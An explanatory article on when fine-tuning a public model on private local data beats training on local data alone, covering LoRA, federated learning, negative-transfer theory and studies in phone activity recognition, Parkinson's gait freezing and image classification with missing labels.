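# Fine-tuning a public model on private local data: when it beats training alone, and when it fails

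## How a public model is adapted on private data, and what it must beat

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a machine-learning model already trained on other data. It is the usual way to adapt a general model to a specific purpose, and it suits data that their holders cannot share. A coordinator, such as a company or a university, trains a model on public or volunteered data and distributes copies. Each participant, such as a phone user or a hospital, then continues training its copy on records that never leave the phone or the hospital. Each participant ends up with a slightly different model, fitted to one person's gait or one hospital's patients.

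Fine-tuning a public model is attractive because the participant has only a few examples of the kind it needs, while the coordinator has many that are roughly similar. But the fine-tuned model does not always beat one trained on the participant's own examples alone.

### The arrangement, step by step

*Privacy-Preserving Personal Model Training* (Servia-Rodríguez, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives an early and unusually explicit description of how a public model is adapted on private data. Its running example is a phone that uses its motion sensors to detect whether the owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs.

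1. The coordinator trains the starting model, the *public model*, on its own servers. If public data are too scarce, it recruits volunteers, perhaps for a reward. It can also train with differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise so that no one person's records leave a strong trace in the finished weights.
2. A new phone registers with the server and downloads the weights, either from the server or from other phones that already hold them.
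3. The phone puts the public model to work at once, with no further training. This is the *as-is model*. The phone shows its guesses to the owner, who confirms or corrects them, and each correction becomes a labelled example.
4. When enough examples have accumulated, the phone resumes training on them, starting from the public weights. The result is the *personal model*, which takes over the job and goes on improving as more examples arrive.

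None of these steps requires the participant to send anything back. Trouble usually starts at the third step, because somebody has to supply the labels. A hospital may already have them in its records, but a phone owner has to enter them by tapping the screen, and few will do so hundreds of times. Local datasets therefore tend to be small, and the whole case for starting from a public model depends on that.

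In some studies, the coordinator trained the "public" model on other people's private records and released only the weights. This doesn't change the comparison between fine-tuning and training alone for a participant who downloads the model, but it does matter to the people whose records were used.

### The rivals

The as-is model is the cheapest rival. If it already does the job, local training wastes effort and may do damage.

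A second alternative is *federated learning*, in which participants train one model together without pooling their data. Kulkarni, Kulkarni and Pant (2020) describe the process in *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning*. In each of many rounds, the server sends the current model to the participants, each trains it briefly on local data and returns only the change in the weights, and the server combines these changes into a single update. Participants can then fine-tune the federated model locally, so the two approaches are often used together. However, federated learning needs participants to stay in contact with the server and send back their weight changes, whereas fine-tuning a public model needs only one download.

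Another baseline is a model trained on all the data pooled together. Law or prudence usually rules out pooling, but researchers can simulate it to measure how much performance suffers when the data stay separate. Adapted models can sometimes beat this baseline. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a phone keyboard completing "I live in the state of", where a single model trained on everybody's typing suggests the same state to every user, wherever they live.

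The most important comparison is with the *local-only model*, which starts from random weights and trains only on one participant's data. Suppose a study reports that the as-is model gets 70% of cases right and the personal model 85%. If a local-only model would have scored 80%, starting from the public model added five points. If it would have scored 90%, the public start lowered accuracy by five points, and the participant should have trained alone. The reported scores show that local training helped, but the study would need a local-only model to show whether starting from the public model was useful.

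Kulkarni and colleagues cite work by Yu and others in which some participants did better with their own models than with the shared one. In some cases the shared model still did worse after fine-tuning, especially when its federated training had used differential privacy or rules that limit any single participant's influence.

Studies still often omit a local-only baseline. Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık (2026), in *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?*, compare six depths of local training but no local-only model, so their results bear on how much to fine-tune, but not on whether to start from the shared model at all. *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025) does compare pooled, local-only, federated and personalised models, but it introduces local-only training as "a performance lower bound", which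 assumes in advance that training alone performs worst.

When the personal model does worse than the local-only model, this is usually called *negative transfer*. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) defines the term as a pre-trained model leading to worse performance than training from scratch. Some authors use the term differently. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026), on small language models that do mathematics, applies it to a model that often ends up worse than it was before fine-tuning. That is also a failure, but a comparison with the as-is model is enough to catch it, and it doesn't show whether the participant would have done better alone.

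### What fine-tuning changes

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is mostly a large table of numbers called weights. Training runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments. Fine-tuning follows the same procedure from a better starting point, the public model's weights, and the participant has to choose which weights to update.

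Updating all the parameters gives the most freedom, but it also takes the most memory and carries the greatest risk of overwriting something useful. At the other extreme, the participant freezes everything except the *output layer*, the last layer of a classifier, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label. If the network produces 512 features and there are ten labels, the participant has 5,130 parameters to fit. The features stay as the coordinator made them, whether or not they suit the participant's data.

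A textbook exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a small image classifier on 30 target images, either from scratch or starting from a network already trained on 600 images from another task. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy was 63.6% when training from scratch, 69.5% when training a new output layer on frozen features, and 76.7% when fine-tuning the whole network. Results from scratch also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points against about one for the other two methods. Fine-tuning the whole network was most accurate partly because the learning rate for the older layers was about thirty times smaller than for the new one. With so few images, according to the textbook, larger updates would have erased what the network had learned.

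The third option is an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that the participant trains while the large model stays fixed. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. Take one weight matrix W with p rows and q columns. LoRA leaves W alone and replaces it in use by

W + BA,

where B has p rows and r columns, A has r rows and q columns, and the *rank* r is a small number such as 4 or 8. (In practice a constant factor also scales the product.) The participant trains r × (p + q) numbers instead of p × q. In GPT-3, the large language model that Hu and colleagues used as their main example, p and q can both be 12,288. Such a matrix holds about 151 million weights, and a rank-4 adapter for it holds 98,304. B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero too and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of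 the public one. After training, the participant can add BA into W once and for all, and the model then runs no slower than before.

The saving is just as large over a whole model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained adapters for the attention layers of Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion weights. The adapters had 4.5 million weights at rank 4 (0.048% of the total) and 35.8 million at rank 32 (0.387%). For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A participant still needs the 350-gigabyte model to use the small file, which may rule out running it on a phone.

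Hu and colleagues found that training only a small adapter did not reduce accuracy. On a standard set of eight language-understanding tasks, an adapter with 0.3 million weights averaged 87.2, against 86.4 for retraining all 125 million weights of the same model. Later results are more mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison over more than 100 tasks in which LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning, and another in which the gap was wider on code and mathematics. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers a plausible explanation for these differences. In its experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. LoRA also needed adapters on all the layers, not just the attention layers, and a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Private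 local datasets are mostly small, so I expect adapters to disappoint more often because of poor settings than because they lack capacity.

Training more of the model does not always give better results, even when computing demands are ignored. Yüksel and colleagues compared options of increasing depth: no local training, the output layer only, an adapter and the output layer, those two plus one or two of the last blocks of the network, and all weights. They started from a shared model produced by federated training on the participants' own data. In one test on small photographs, with labels spread very unevenly among participants and computing demands ignored, one of the three deepest options was best for 53.3% of participants. For the rest, a shallower option or no training did at least as well. When the score included a penalty for computing, using one good depth for everybody was only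 6.5% worse on average than using the best depth for each participant. They set the weights in the penalty formula by hand, so the 6.5% is a rough guide.

### A worked example

The trade-off behind all this fits into a few lines of algebra. Suppose a participant wants to estimate a list of d unknown numbers, the true local parameters. There are n local samples, and each is the true list plus independent noise of variance s² in every position. The local-only estimate is the average of the samples. Its expected squared error, added up over the d positions, is

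V = d·s²/n,

which shrinks as samples accumulate. The public model is another list of d numbers, at squared distance D from the truth. Used as it is, its error is D, however many local samples there are.

A personal model is a compromise between the two: weight w on the public list and 1 − w on the local average. The sampling noise averages out to zero and has nothing to do with the public model's offset, so the two errors simply add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

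error = w²·D + (1 − w)²·V.

The best choice is w = V/(V + D), and the error is then V·D/(V + D), which is smaller than both V and D. Put in d = 10, s² = 1 and D = 0.5. The local-only error is 10/n, so it equals the as-is error at n = 20. That is the crossover point, the amount of local data at which one way of training overtakes another. (Experiments with phone sensors have measured such points in practice.)

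| Local samples n | Local-only | As-is | Half-and-half mix | Best weight on public model | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 60 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.1375 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

At the crossover, the best mix puts half its weight on each side and halves the error, to 0.25. Mixing helps most at this point. If the weight stays at one half while the local data grow to 200 samples, the mix has an error of 0.1375, but training on the local data alone would give 0.05. This kind of loss, called negative transfer, sets in at n = 60. In general, the mix loses to local-only training exactly when the weight on the public model is more than twice the best weight. The table also shows the opposite mistake. With five samples, the half-and-half mix puts too much weight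 on the local data and does worse than the as-is model.

In this simple setting, a bad public model does no harm unless its weight is badly set. If D is 5,000, the best weight is almost zero, so the participant is left with essentially the local average and loses nothing.

Real fine-tuning has no explicit setting for w, but other settings, such as the number of training steps, have the same effect. If training starts at the public list and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the local average at each step, the weight left on the public model is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, after seven steps and about 0.09 after 23. Seven steps would suit a participant with 20 samples, and 23 would suit one with 200. A coordinator might well send out a fixed number of steps with the model, but that number would be right for only one amount of local data. The participant cannot compute the right number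 either, since D depends on the unknown truth. Participants usually hold back some local examples and see which setting does best on them, which is hardest when examples are few.

### What theory adds for richer models

The example makes two assumptions that do not hold for realistic models. It assumes that the local data has one solution, which training reaches if it runs long enough, and that the local-only baseline is a plain average with nothing added to improve it.

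Mansour and colleagues prove error bounds for models in general that show the same basic trade-off. The bound for the local-only model shrinks with the square root of the number of local examples. The bound for a shared model shrinks with the square root of everyone's examples combined, but it has an extra term, the *discrepancy*. This is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's average loss on the local data and on the shared data. More local data cannot reduce it. They note that a keyboard user supplies hundreds of examples to a model whose complexity is in the millions, so the local-only bound guarantees nothing. The bounds only limit how large each model's error can be, so comparing them does not settle which model is better.

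Cheng, Chadha and Duchi (2022), in *Federated Asymptotics*, computed the errors themselves for linear regression with more weights than local examples. In this setting, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the local data perfectly. Training ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, whether that is the public model or zero. The starting point affects the result however long training runs, because the local data don't constrain the weights in most directions.

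Write g for the number of weights per local example, R for the squared distance from the shared model to the participant's true weights, and Z for the squared distance from zero to those true weights. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and in the limit of many participants and very large models, the errors are:

- as-is: R
- fine-tuned until it fits the local data: R·(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1)
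- local-only: Z·(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1)

With g = 2, R = 1, Z = 4 and noise s² = 0.25, the as-is model has an error of 1, the fine-tuned model 0.75 and the local-only model 2.25. If the noise rises to s² = 1, the fine-tuned error rises to 1.5, worse than the as-is model, because the extra training is now mostly fitting noise. As in the worked example, the participant can correct this by adding a penalty on the personal model's distance from the shared model. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with the best penalty strength, the personal model beats both the as-is and the local-only model, even when the local-only model has a well-tuned penalty of its own.

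That guarantee assumes that R is no larger than Z, meaning that the shared model is at least as close to the participant's truth as a blank start is. This is reasonable in the original setting, where the shared model is an average over many related participants. It may be false for a public model from a different population, and then, by the same formulas, fine-tuning does worse than local-only training.

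Cheng and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on handwritten characters, small photographs, lines from Shakespeare and posts from a programming forum, and the fine-tuned models beat both alternatives on all four. But every method, including the local one, trained only the last layer of a network that had already learned its features elsewhere, so the local models had an advantage that a model trained only on local data would lack.

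Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, study the case that the assumption excludes. Their local-only baseline is ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero with the best possible strength. Their transfer method instead pulls the weights towards one or more public models. Even when its pull is perfectly tuned, the transfer method can do worse than this baseline. Reducing the pull's strength to zero leaves plain regression rather than the local-only model, and plain regression does worse than regression with a good pull towards zero. The worked example showed that a badly set pull does harm, but a well-set pull also does harm if its direction is worse than the one the participant would have used alone.

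In the simplest setting studied, one public model is sure to help if the mismatch between the tasks plus the noise from the public model's own training is less than the squared size of the true local weights. The noise term is d·t²/(|d − N| − 1), where d is the number of weights, N is the number of public training examples and t² is the noise variance in those examples. This term becomes very large when N is close to d, so a public model trained on about as many examples as it has weights is the worst kind to start from. Suppose d = 128, N = 64, the noise variance and the mismatch are each 0.5, and the true weights have squared size 1. The mismatch and noise terms then add up to about 1.52, so one public model doesn't meet this condition. With two such models, the threshold rises from 1 to 2.5 because their independent errors partly cancel, and 1.52 is well below it.

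When a public model is trained on fewer examples (N) than it has weights (d), its weights are too small on average, by the factor N/d, and averaging many such models doesn't remove this bias. Boharon and Dar correct it by rescaling, which can help only if there are more than 1 + d/N models, or at least four in the case above. *SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso* (2026) uses the public model as an extra feature in the local model instead of as a starting point, and estimates only what the public model leaves unexplained. In the paper's theory, this approach is robust to negative transfer.

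Unlike linear regression, neural networks learn features. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analyzed transfer in very wide networks in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*. In a simplified linear version, with unlimited public data, features from the public task always help a local task that has anything in common with it. With limited public data, the network also learns features that reflect chance patterns in its sample. Transfer can then help a participant with few examples but hurt one with many, who would have learned the right features by training alone. Their tests on small photographs support only the predicted benefit. Stronger public features lowered the error when local examples were scarce, and the advantage faded as examples were added.

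Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, found a less obvious way that a public model can reduce accuracy. They analysed a small image-type network that takes a share of its weights from a public model and starts the rest at random. The public and local data contain a shared signal, a signal specific to each task, and noise. A public model trained on plenty of clean data ends up with large weights. If the shared signal is strong, those weights help the network detect it in the local data. If it is very weak, they amplify the local noise, which the network then memorises. A better-trained public model can therefore do more harm than a poor one. In simulations with 1,000 public and 100 local examples, accuracy fell below that of training from scratch when the shared signal was zero.

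In the same paper's tests on real photographs, starting from a pretrained model always improved accuracy. For a task with 20 kinds of object, accuracy was 68.35% from scratch, 70.95% with weights from a model trained on 40 other kinds, and 80.35% with weights from one trained on 80. But all the pictures came from a single collection, so the shared signal was presumably strong. A hospital that downloads a model built on another hospital's patients can't assume the same.

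## Recognising movement from phone and body sensors

People walk and climb stairs differently, so an activity classifier trained on other people's data makes mistakes that one trained on the phone owner's data would avoid. In 2017, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues tested their scheme on activity recognition, using readings from the phone's accelerometer, which measures motion many times a second.

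### Thirty-four strangers and one owner

The data came from WISDM, a public dataset recorded from 35 people who carried an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while they walked, jogged, went up and down stairs, sat and stood. Each sample covers ten seconds and has 43 features, such as the average acceleration along each axis. There are 5,418 samples, or about 150 per person. The classifier was a neural network with 6,406 parameters and one hidden layer of 128 units.

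Each person took a turn as the participant, and the other 34 supplied the data for the public model. The researchers set aside a fifth of the participant's samples for testing. They used up to 60% of the participant's samples for training and up to 20% to decide when to stop training, adding samples one at a time. At each training set size, they trained a personal model and a local-only model.

With only a few local samples, retraining made the public model worse. The personal model overtook the as-is model at about 20 samples, a little over three minutes of labelled movement, and kept improving. The local-only model overtook the personal model at about 163 samples.

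The second crossover point is much weaker evidence than the first, because the average person had about 90 training samples and only one person in the collection had 163 or more. For nearly everyone, starting from the public model helped at every amount of data available, and nobody knows how much more data it would have taken to end that advantage.

The early drop in accuracy resembles what happened to the half-and-half mix with five samples in the worked example. A handful of samples can't cover six activities. The early-stopping rule probably helped little, because the set it relied on also started with one sample.

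A more careful method can avoid the drop. *BayaHAR* (Burzer and Beigl, 2026) stores one typical point, or prototype, for each activity and labels new movement by the nearest prototype. The prototypes start from the public classifier, and a Bayesian formula combines them with the owner's examples, much like the weighted mix in the worked example. Three seconds of labelled movement per activity raised macro-F1 on new users by 2.76 to 33.44 points across four datasets. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and counts rare activities as much as common ones. A version that needs only a list of the activities performed, without their timing, gained 0.56 to 32.13 points. These are gains over the as-is model, not over local-only training.

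Computing power was not much of an obstacle even in 2017. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues retrained the activity model in tens of seconds at most and got each prediction in milliseconds. *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes personalising a model on GAP9, a small embedded chip, by training on each sample only once. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, with a largest gain of 17.38%, but the comparison was again only with the as-is model.

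The 2017 test used the same six labels for all 35 people. The authors did not expect their scheme to work when each participant has different labels, as in recognising particular faces or speakers.

### How well training alone can do

Earlier results from the Fordham University group that collected the WISDM data favour local training far more strongly. *The Impact of Personalization on Smartphone-Based Activity Recognition* (Weiss and Lockhart, 2012) reports a test with 59 people and the same 43 features. Neural networks trained only on the owner's data, about 144 examples each, were right 98.7% of the time, compared with 67.8% for networks trained on the other 58 people.

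*The Benefits of Personalized Smartphone-Based Activity Recognition Models* (Lockhart and Weiss, 2014) varied the amount of data for three kinds of classifier. Once they had two examples per activity, or twelve in all, all three local-only models clearly beat the model trained on other people's data. The paper also tested models trained on the owner's examples combined with everyone else's. With one example per activity, this mixture beat the local-only model for two of the three classifiers, but with two or three examples, the local-only model was well ahead.

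Other people's data stopped helping after about a dozen examples in one study and after 163 in the other. This is partly because mixing data is a poor substitute for fine-tuning. When data from 59 people is mixed, the owner's examples are a tiny share of the total and are outweighed by everyone else's. Fine-tuning ends with training on the owner's examples alone, so it might have done much better.

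That doesn't explain why the local-only network needed so many samples in 2017. One likely reason is that the 2017 count was a total, in which common activities could outnumber rare ones, whereas Lockhart and Weiss counted examples per activity. The choice of classifier may matter too. Random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, reached 98.7% with twelve examples per activity. A better local-only model could well have outperformed the personal model with far fewer than 163 samples.

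Both groups' figures probably overstate performance in everyday use. Ten seconds of walking look much like the next ten, because the shoes and the phone's angle are the same. If one stretch is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test is too easy. *Let's (not) stick together* (2015) showed that this similarity biases cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts. The similarity raises the score of any model trained on the owner's data, whatever weights the model started from, but not the score of the as-is model. Tested on data from another day, the personal model might need more than 20 samples to beat the as-is model.

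More recent work supports local training but also shows its limits. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from 15 people doing eight activities, with between 1,420 and 1,920 short windows per person. On each person's own test data, the local-only network beat a network trained on pooled data from all 15 people, even though the pool included that person's data. The researchers then removed one activity from each person's data, and the local-only networks necessarily scored zero on the missing activity. Someone with plenty of labelled walking data but no jogging data still needs a model that learned jogging from other people.

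### What FedHealth improved on

*FedHealth* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme for wearable devices that combines federated learning with local fine-tuning, and tests it on recordings of 30 people who wore a phone at the waist. Data from 25 of them trained a cloud model, and the other five stood in for isolated users whose data could not be shared. After federated training with encrypted weights, each user fine-tuned the updated cloud model on their own data.

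In that last step, the users froze the network's convolution layers, which detect short patterns in the signal, and retrained the layers above them. The quantity to minimise was

error on local labels + 0.01 × ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

where C₁ and C₂ are covariance matrices computed from the weights of the cloud and personal networks, and d is the number of features. The second term is the alignment loss. It grows as the personal network's weights take on a different pattern of correlations from the cloud network's, so it works as a pull towards the starting model.

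FedHealth averaged 99.4% accuracy over the five users, against 94.1% for the "NoFed" baseline. NoFed is the cloud model used unchanged, although its name could be read as meaning a user training alone. The 5.3-point gain therefore reflects the combined effect of federation, local training and the alignment loss.

Most of the gain probably comes from local training. In a separate comparison, the methods that adapted the model to each user beat no adaptation by about four points, and ordinary fine-tuning without the alignment loss also did well. The experiment can't show whether the users needed the cloud model, because Chen and colleagues trained no local-only network. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, also averaged 94.1% and beat the cloud network for four of the five users, but the researchers don't say whose data they trained it on.

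The test was also small. For one user, FedHealth raised the share of walking that the model recognised from 70.4% to 88.9%. Those percentages fit a test set of 27 windows, which would mean the model recognised five more windows than before.

### How much public data is enough

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues ran a second test, on text, to examine the coordinator's side of the arrangement. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and needs no labels. They imagined the participant as a researcher who wanted to sort confidential reading by subject. Training runs in rounds, and the log likelihood measures how well the model accounts for the text.

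The researchers describe a test in which the public model would be trained on Wikipedia and then personalised with papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the first experiment, however, both sets of documents came from NIPS. They trained the public model on half the collection and gave the participant 300 of the remaining papers. The personal model outperformed the local-only model at every round, but the public data was about as suitable as a participant could hope for. When the researchers varied the public set from 100 to 1,000 documents, most of the benefit came from the first 100.

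In a later and somewhat harder experiment, the public model was trained on 1,000 assorted Wikipedia articles, and each participant had 500 articles on a single topic, such as British history. Across ten topics, starting from the public model improved the likelihood by an average of 3.85% over the first ten rounds of training and cut the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed target by 37.8%. These figures measure early progress and do not show how models with and without the public start would compare if both were trained until they stopped improving.

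For movement data, the number of people matters more than the number of samples. Lockhart and Weiss found that a universal model trained on five people with ten seconds per activity beat one trained on two people with a minute each, although the second had more data in total. On a larger collection with simpler activities, accuracy improved little beyond about 210 people.

A public model built from too few people may be worse than none. Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget*, studied sensors that pick up muscle activity in the forearm, which a prosthetic hand can use to recognise intended gestures. For each person in three databases, they trained a network on everybody else and fine-tuned it on a few repetitions of each gesture. The rival was a simple classifier of the kind clinics use, fitted to the same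 repetitions from that person alone. These are the macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, after three repetitions:

| People in the database | Fine-tuned network | Simple classifier, local data only |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.830 | 0.593 |
| 40 | 0.967 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.588 | 0.802 |

Odeyemi and Zhang blame the failure in the last row on the small number of people. That is plausible, though the databases also differ in sensors and sampling rates. The as-is model's score would not have predicted the failure, since it was higher in the ten-person database (0.154), where fine-tuning did worse than local training, than in the 27-person database (0.103), where fine-tuning did much better.

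Their results also depended heavily on which layers the participant retrained. In the 27-person database, retraining the whole network on one repetition per gesture brought the score to 0.523, while retraining only the output layer brought it to 0.169. The network's existing features did not separate a new person's gestures well enough for a new output layer to classify them.

### Freezing of gait in six groups of patients

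Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which the feet briefly stop moving forward although the person intends to walk. Specialists usually measure it by reviewing video frame by frame. Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the episodes in data from motion sensors on the pelvis, lower legs and feet (*Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*).

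The starting model was trained on recordings from 85 patients at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Those recordings are not public, so a clinic that adopted the model would be building on other patients' private data. The researchers then adapted the model to six external cohorts totalling 256 patients, always testing on patients whose recordings they had left out of training. Each participant here is an institution or research project, not a person.

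The model's agreement with human experts was measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the percentage of time a patient spends frozen, the correlation was 0.886 at Leuven but averaged only 0.562 on the external cohorts. For the number of freezing episodes, the external average was 0.298.

Fine-tuning raised these averages to 0.732 and 0.623 with 50 minutes of local recordings, after which more data added little. Training from scratch levelled off later and lower, at 0.708 after 90 minutes for time frozen and at 0.528 after 270 minutes for the number of episodes. On average, then, starting from the Leuven model saved data and gave a better result. The separate cohorts look less uniform. With 50 minutes of local data, agreement was as follows:

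| Cohort | Notable difference from Leuven | Time frozen: as-is | Time frozen: fine-tuned | Time frozen: local-only | Episodes: fine-tuned | Episodes: local-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Wider definition of freezing | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.932 | 0.480 | 0.539 |
| Federal | One sensor | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.676 | 0.385 | 0.105 |
| Twente | One sensor | 0.610 | 0.838 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 0.825 |
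| Xuanwu | One or two sensors | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.522 | 0.923 | 0.596 |
| Radboud | Walks with deliberate stops | 0.481 | 0.761 | 0.444 | 0.655 | 0.189 |
| Mobilise-D | Milder symptoms | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.337 | 0.418 | 0.187 |

In three of the six cohorts, the local-only model was better at estimating time frozen, and at Stanford it was better on both measures. The Stanford raters appear to have counted long spells of shuffling as freezing, which the Leuven model had learned not to do. At Federal and Twente, patients wore one sensor, but the model was built for five. The researchers filled the missing channels with zeros, and the as-is model produced many false alarms.

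Fine-tuning worked best where the sensors matched but the walking task or the patients differed, as at Radboud and in Mobilise-D. Xuanwu is an exception, because the Leuven model worked well there from the start even though patients had at most two sensors. With only six cohorts, the pattern is only a reasonable guess about when a public model hurts performance.

At Radboud, the model without fine-tuning often mistook deliberate stops for freezing. The researchers simulated an expert who corrected this model's output by deleting every false alarm from recordings that contained no freezing. Agreement on time frozen rose to 0.893, compared with 0.761 from fine-tuning. A real reviewer would miss some errors, but a clinic that already plans to check the output may gain more from checking than from fine-tuning.

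The averages for large amounts of data should be read with caution. Stanford's recordings ran out at 60 minutes, Federal's at 120, and Mobilise-D's and Xuanwu's at 150. When a cohort ran out, Yang and colleagues carried its last score forward, so by 270 minutes only Radboud and Twente were still contributing new results. With more data, local-only training might have caught up in other cohorts.

### Why training alone catches up sooner on a phone

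On phones, local-only training overtook fine-tuning or looked likely to, but in the average over the gait cohorts it never did. The main reason is probably that a phone model serves one owner, whose walk today resembles the walk it was trained on, while a clinic's model has to work on new patients. The clinic's model therefore needs examples from many people, and the Leuven model had already been trained on data from 85.

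Minutes of recording are a poor measure of that variety. Fifty minutes might come from five patients at Stanford or from fifty in Mobilise-D. The Stanford cohort had only seven patients, who all walked the same slalom course many times, so its data are the closest to those from a phone with one owner. It was also the only cohort where local-only training performed best on both measures.

The phone models also had an easier task. Each sample consisted of 43 features that engineers had already designed, so a local-only network only had to learn which combinations meant "stairs". The gait network worked directly from the sensor signals and had to learn useful features first. Much of a public model's benefit to a participant comes from supplying such features, so it helps less when engineers have already designed them.

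The number of labels affects how much fine-tuning helps, even when the task stays the same. *Sedentary Behavior Classification for Wearable Sensors with a CNN-BiLSTM Model* (2026) compares a network trained from scratch with a fine-tuned one. With all the labels from hip sensors, the two did equally well. The network trained from scratch fell to 85.70% with a tenth of the labels and to 72.34% with a hundredth, far behind the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning helped much less with wrist sensors.

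Even a broader public model still needs to be compared with training from scratch. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained models on unlabelled wrist recordings from about 14,000 people and tested the models' features on other datasets, including three for freezing of gait. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is a perfect ranking. On two of the three, the best pre-trained model scored 91.6 and 95.0, while networks trained from scratch scored at most 63.6 and 87.6. On the third, a network trained from scratch scored 80.5 and beat most of the pre-trained models.

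Some of the gap in the gait study may come from the training schedule. Yang and colleagues gave every fine-tuned model 3,000 updates. The models trained from scratch got 50 passes through the data with one recording per update, so ten one-minute recordings allowed 500 updates and fifty allowed 2,500. When there were few recordings, the from-scratch models therefore had little training as well as little data, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

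## Public digits, private letters: labels the public data lack

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues did not expect their scheme to work for participants with different labels. Whether it can work depends on how the labels differ.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A *new local label* is one that the participant has examples of but the public data lack. For instance, someone with a few labelled letters might download a model trained only on the digits 0 to 9.

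A *missing local label* is one that the participant's model must predict even though the participant has no examples of it, such as jogging for a phone owner who has never recorded a jog.

The public and local data can also use the same label with different meanings. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Ye, Fang and colleagues, 2023) calls this label preference skew. Participants i and j have the same distribution of inputs x but assign the labels y differently, so P_i(x) = P_j(x) while P_i(y|x) ≠ P_j(y|x). In the paper's example, people label the intention behind a picture, which two people may interpret differently. The gait study had a mismatch of this kind because Stanford used a wider definition of freezing.

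Training on local data can correct a difference in what a label means, because every local example uses the label in its local sense. Until the model has learned from enough local examples to override its public training, however, that training biases it towards the wrong answer. This may be partly why local-only training did so well at Stanford.

### Adding a new label

The output layer holds a separate list of weights for each label. If f(x) is the list of features that the network computes from an image x, the score for label c is the product w_c·f(x), and the network converts the scores into probabilities p_c that add up to one. To switch from digits to six letters, the participant throws away the ten lists for the digits, puts in six new ones and trains them on the local letters. Each training image changes the weights by the rule

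w_c ← w_c + η·(t_c − p_c)·f(x),

where η is the learning rate and t_c is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others. Suppose the six letters start with equal probabilities. An image of an "a" then moves the weights for "a" five-sixths of a step towards that image's features, and moves the weights for each other letter one-sixth of a step away.

The rule works for any set of labels, whether or not the coordinator has heard of them. But the new weights contain nothing that the coordinator learned, so the whole benefit of the public model has to come through the features. If the digits never required the network to notice what separates "b" from "h", a new output layer cannot recover the difference, and the participant has to retrain deeper layers. (Where new labels arrive all the time, as in face recognition, systems usually compare lists of features, called embeddings, and avoid retraining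 the output layer.)

### Why local training gives no evidence about a missing label

When a label is missing from the local data, t_c is 0 on every local image. Each training step therefore pushes that label's weights away from the features of those images, and the label's score falls. The participant won't notice, because the examples held back for testing lack the label too.

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect. An image classifier trained on the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was fine-tuned on sketches, paintings and cartoons of half the objects in its test. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the half with local examples, but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the other half. A participant who tested only on local data would have missed the fall.

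When Mai and colleagues restricted the fine-tuned network's choice to the missing labels, it told them apart at least as well as before fine-tuning, and its features for them had improved. Its accuracy on the missing labels had fallen almost entirely because their scores were now too low relative to those of the labels seen in fine-tuning. Adding one constant to the scores of all the missing labels recovered much of the lost accuracy.

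The difficulty is choosing the constant without any examples. Mai and colleagues tried two methods. One measures, on the local images, how far the missing labels' scores lie below those of the other wrong labels. The other hides some of the local labels during a trial run and finds the constant that would have rescued them. Accuracy over all labels, in per cent, was as follows:

| Test images | As-is | Fine-tuned | Corrected by score gap | Corrected by trial run | Trained on every label |
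|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches, paintings and cartoons | 23.6 | 43.3 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 71.1 |
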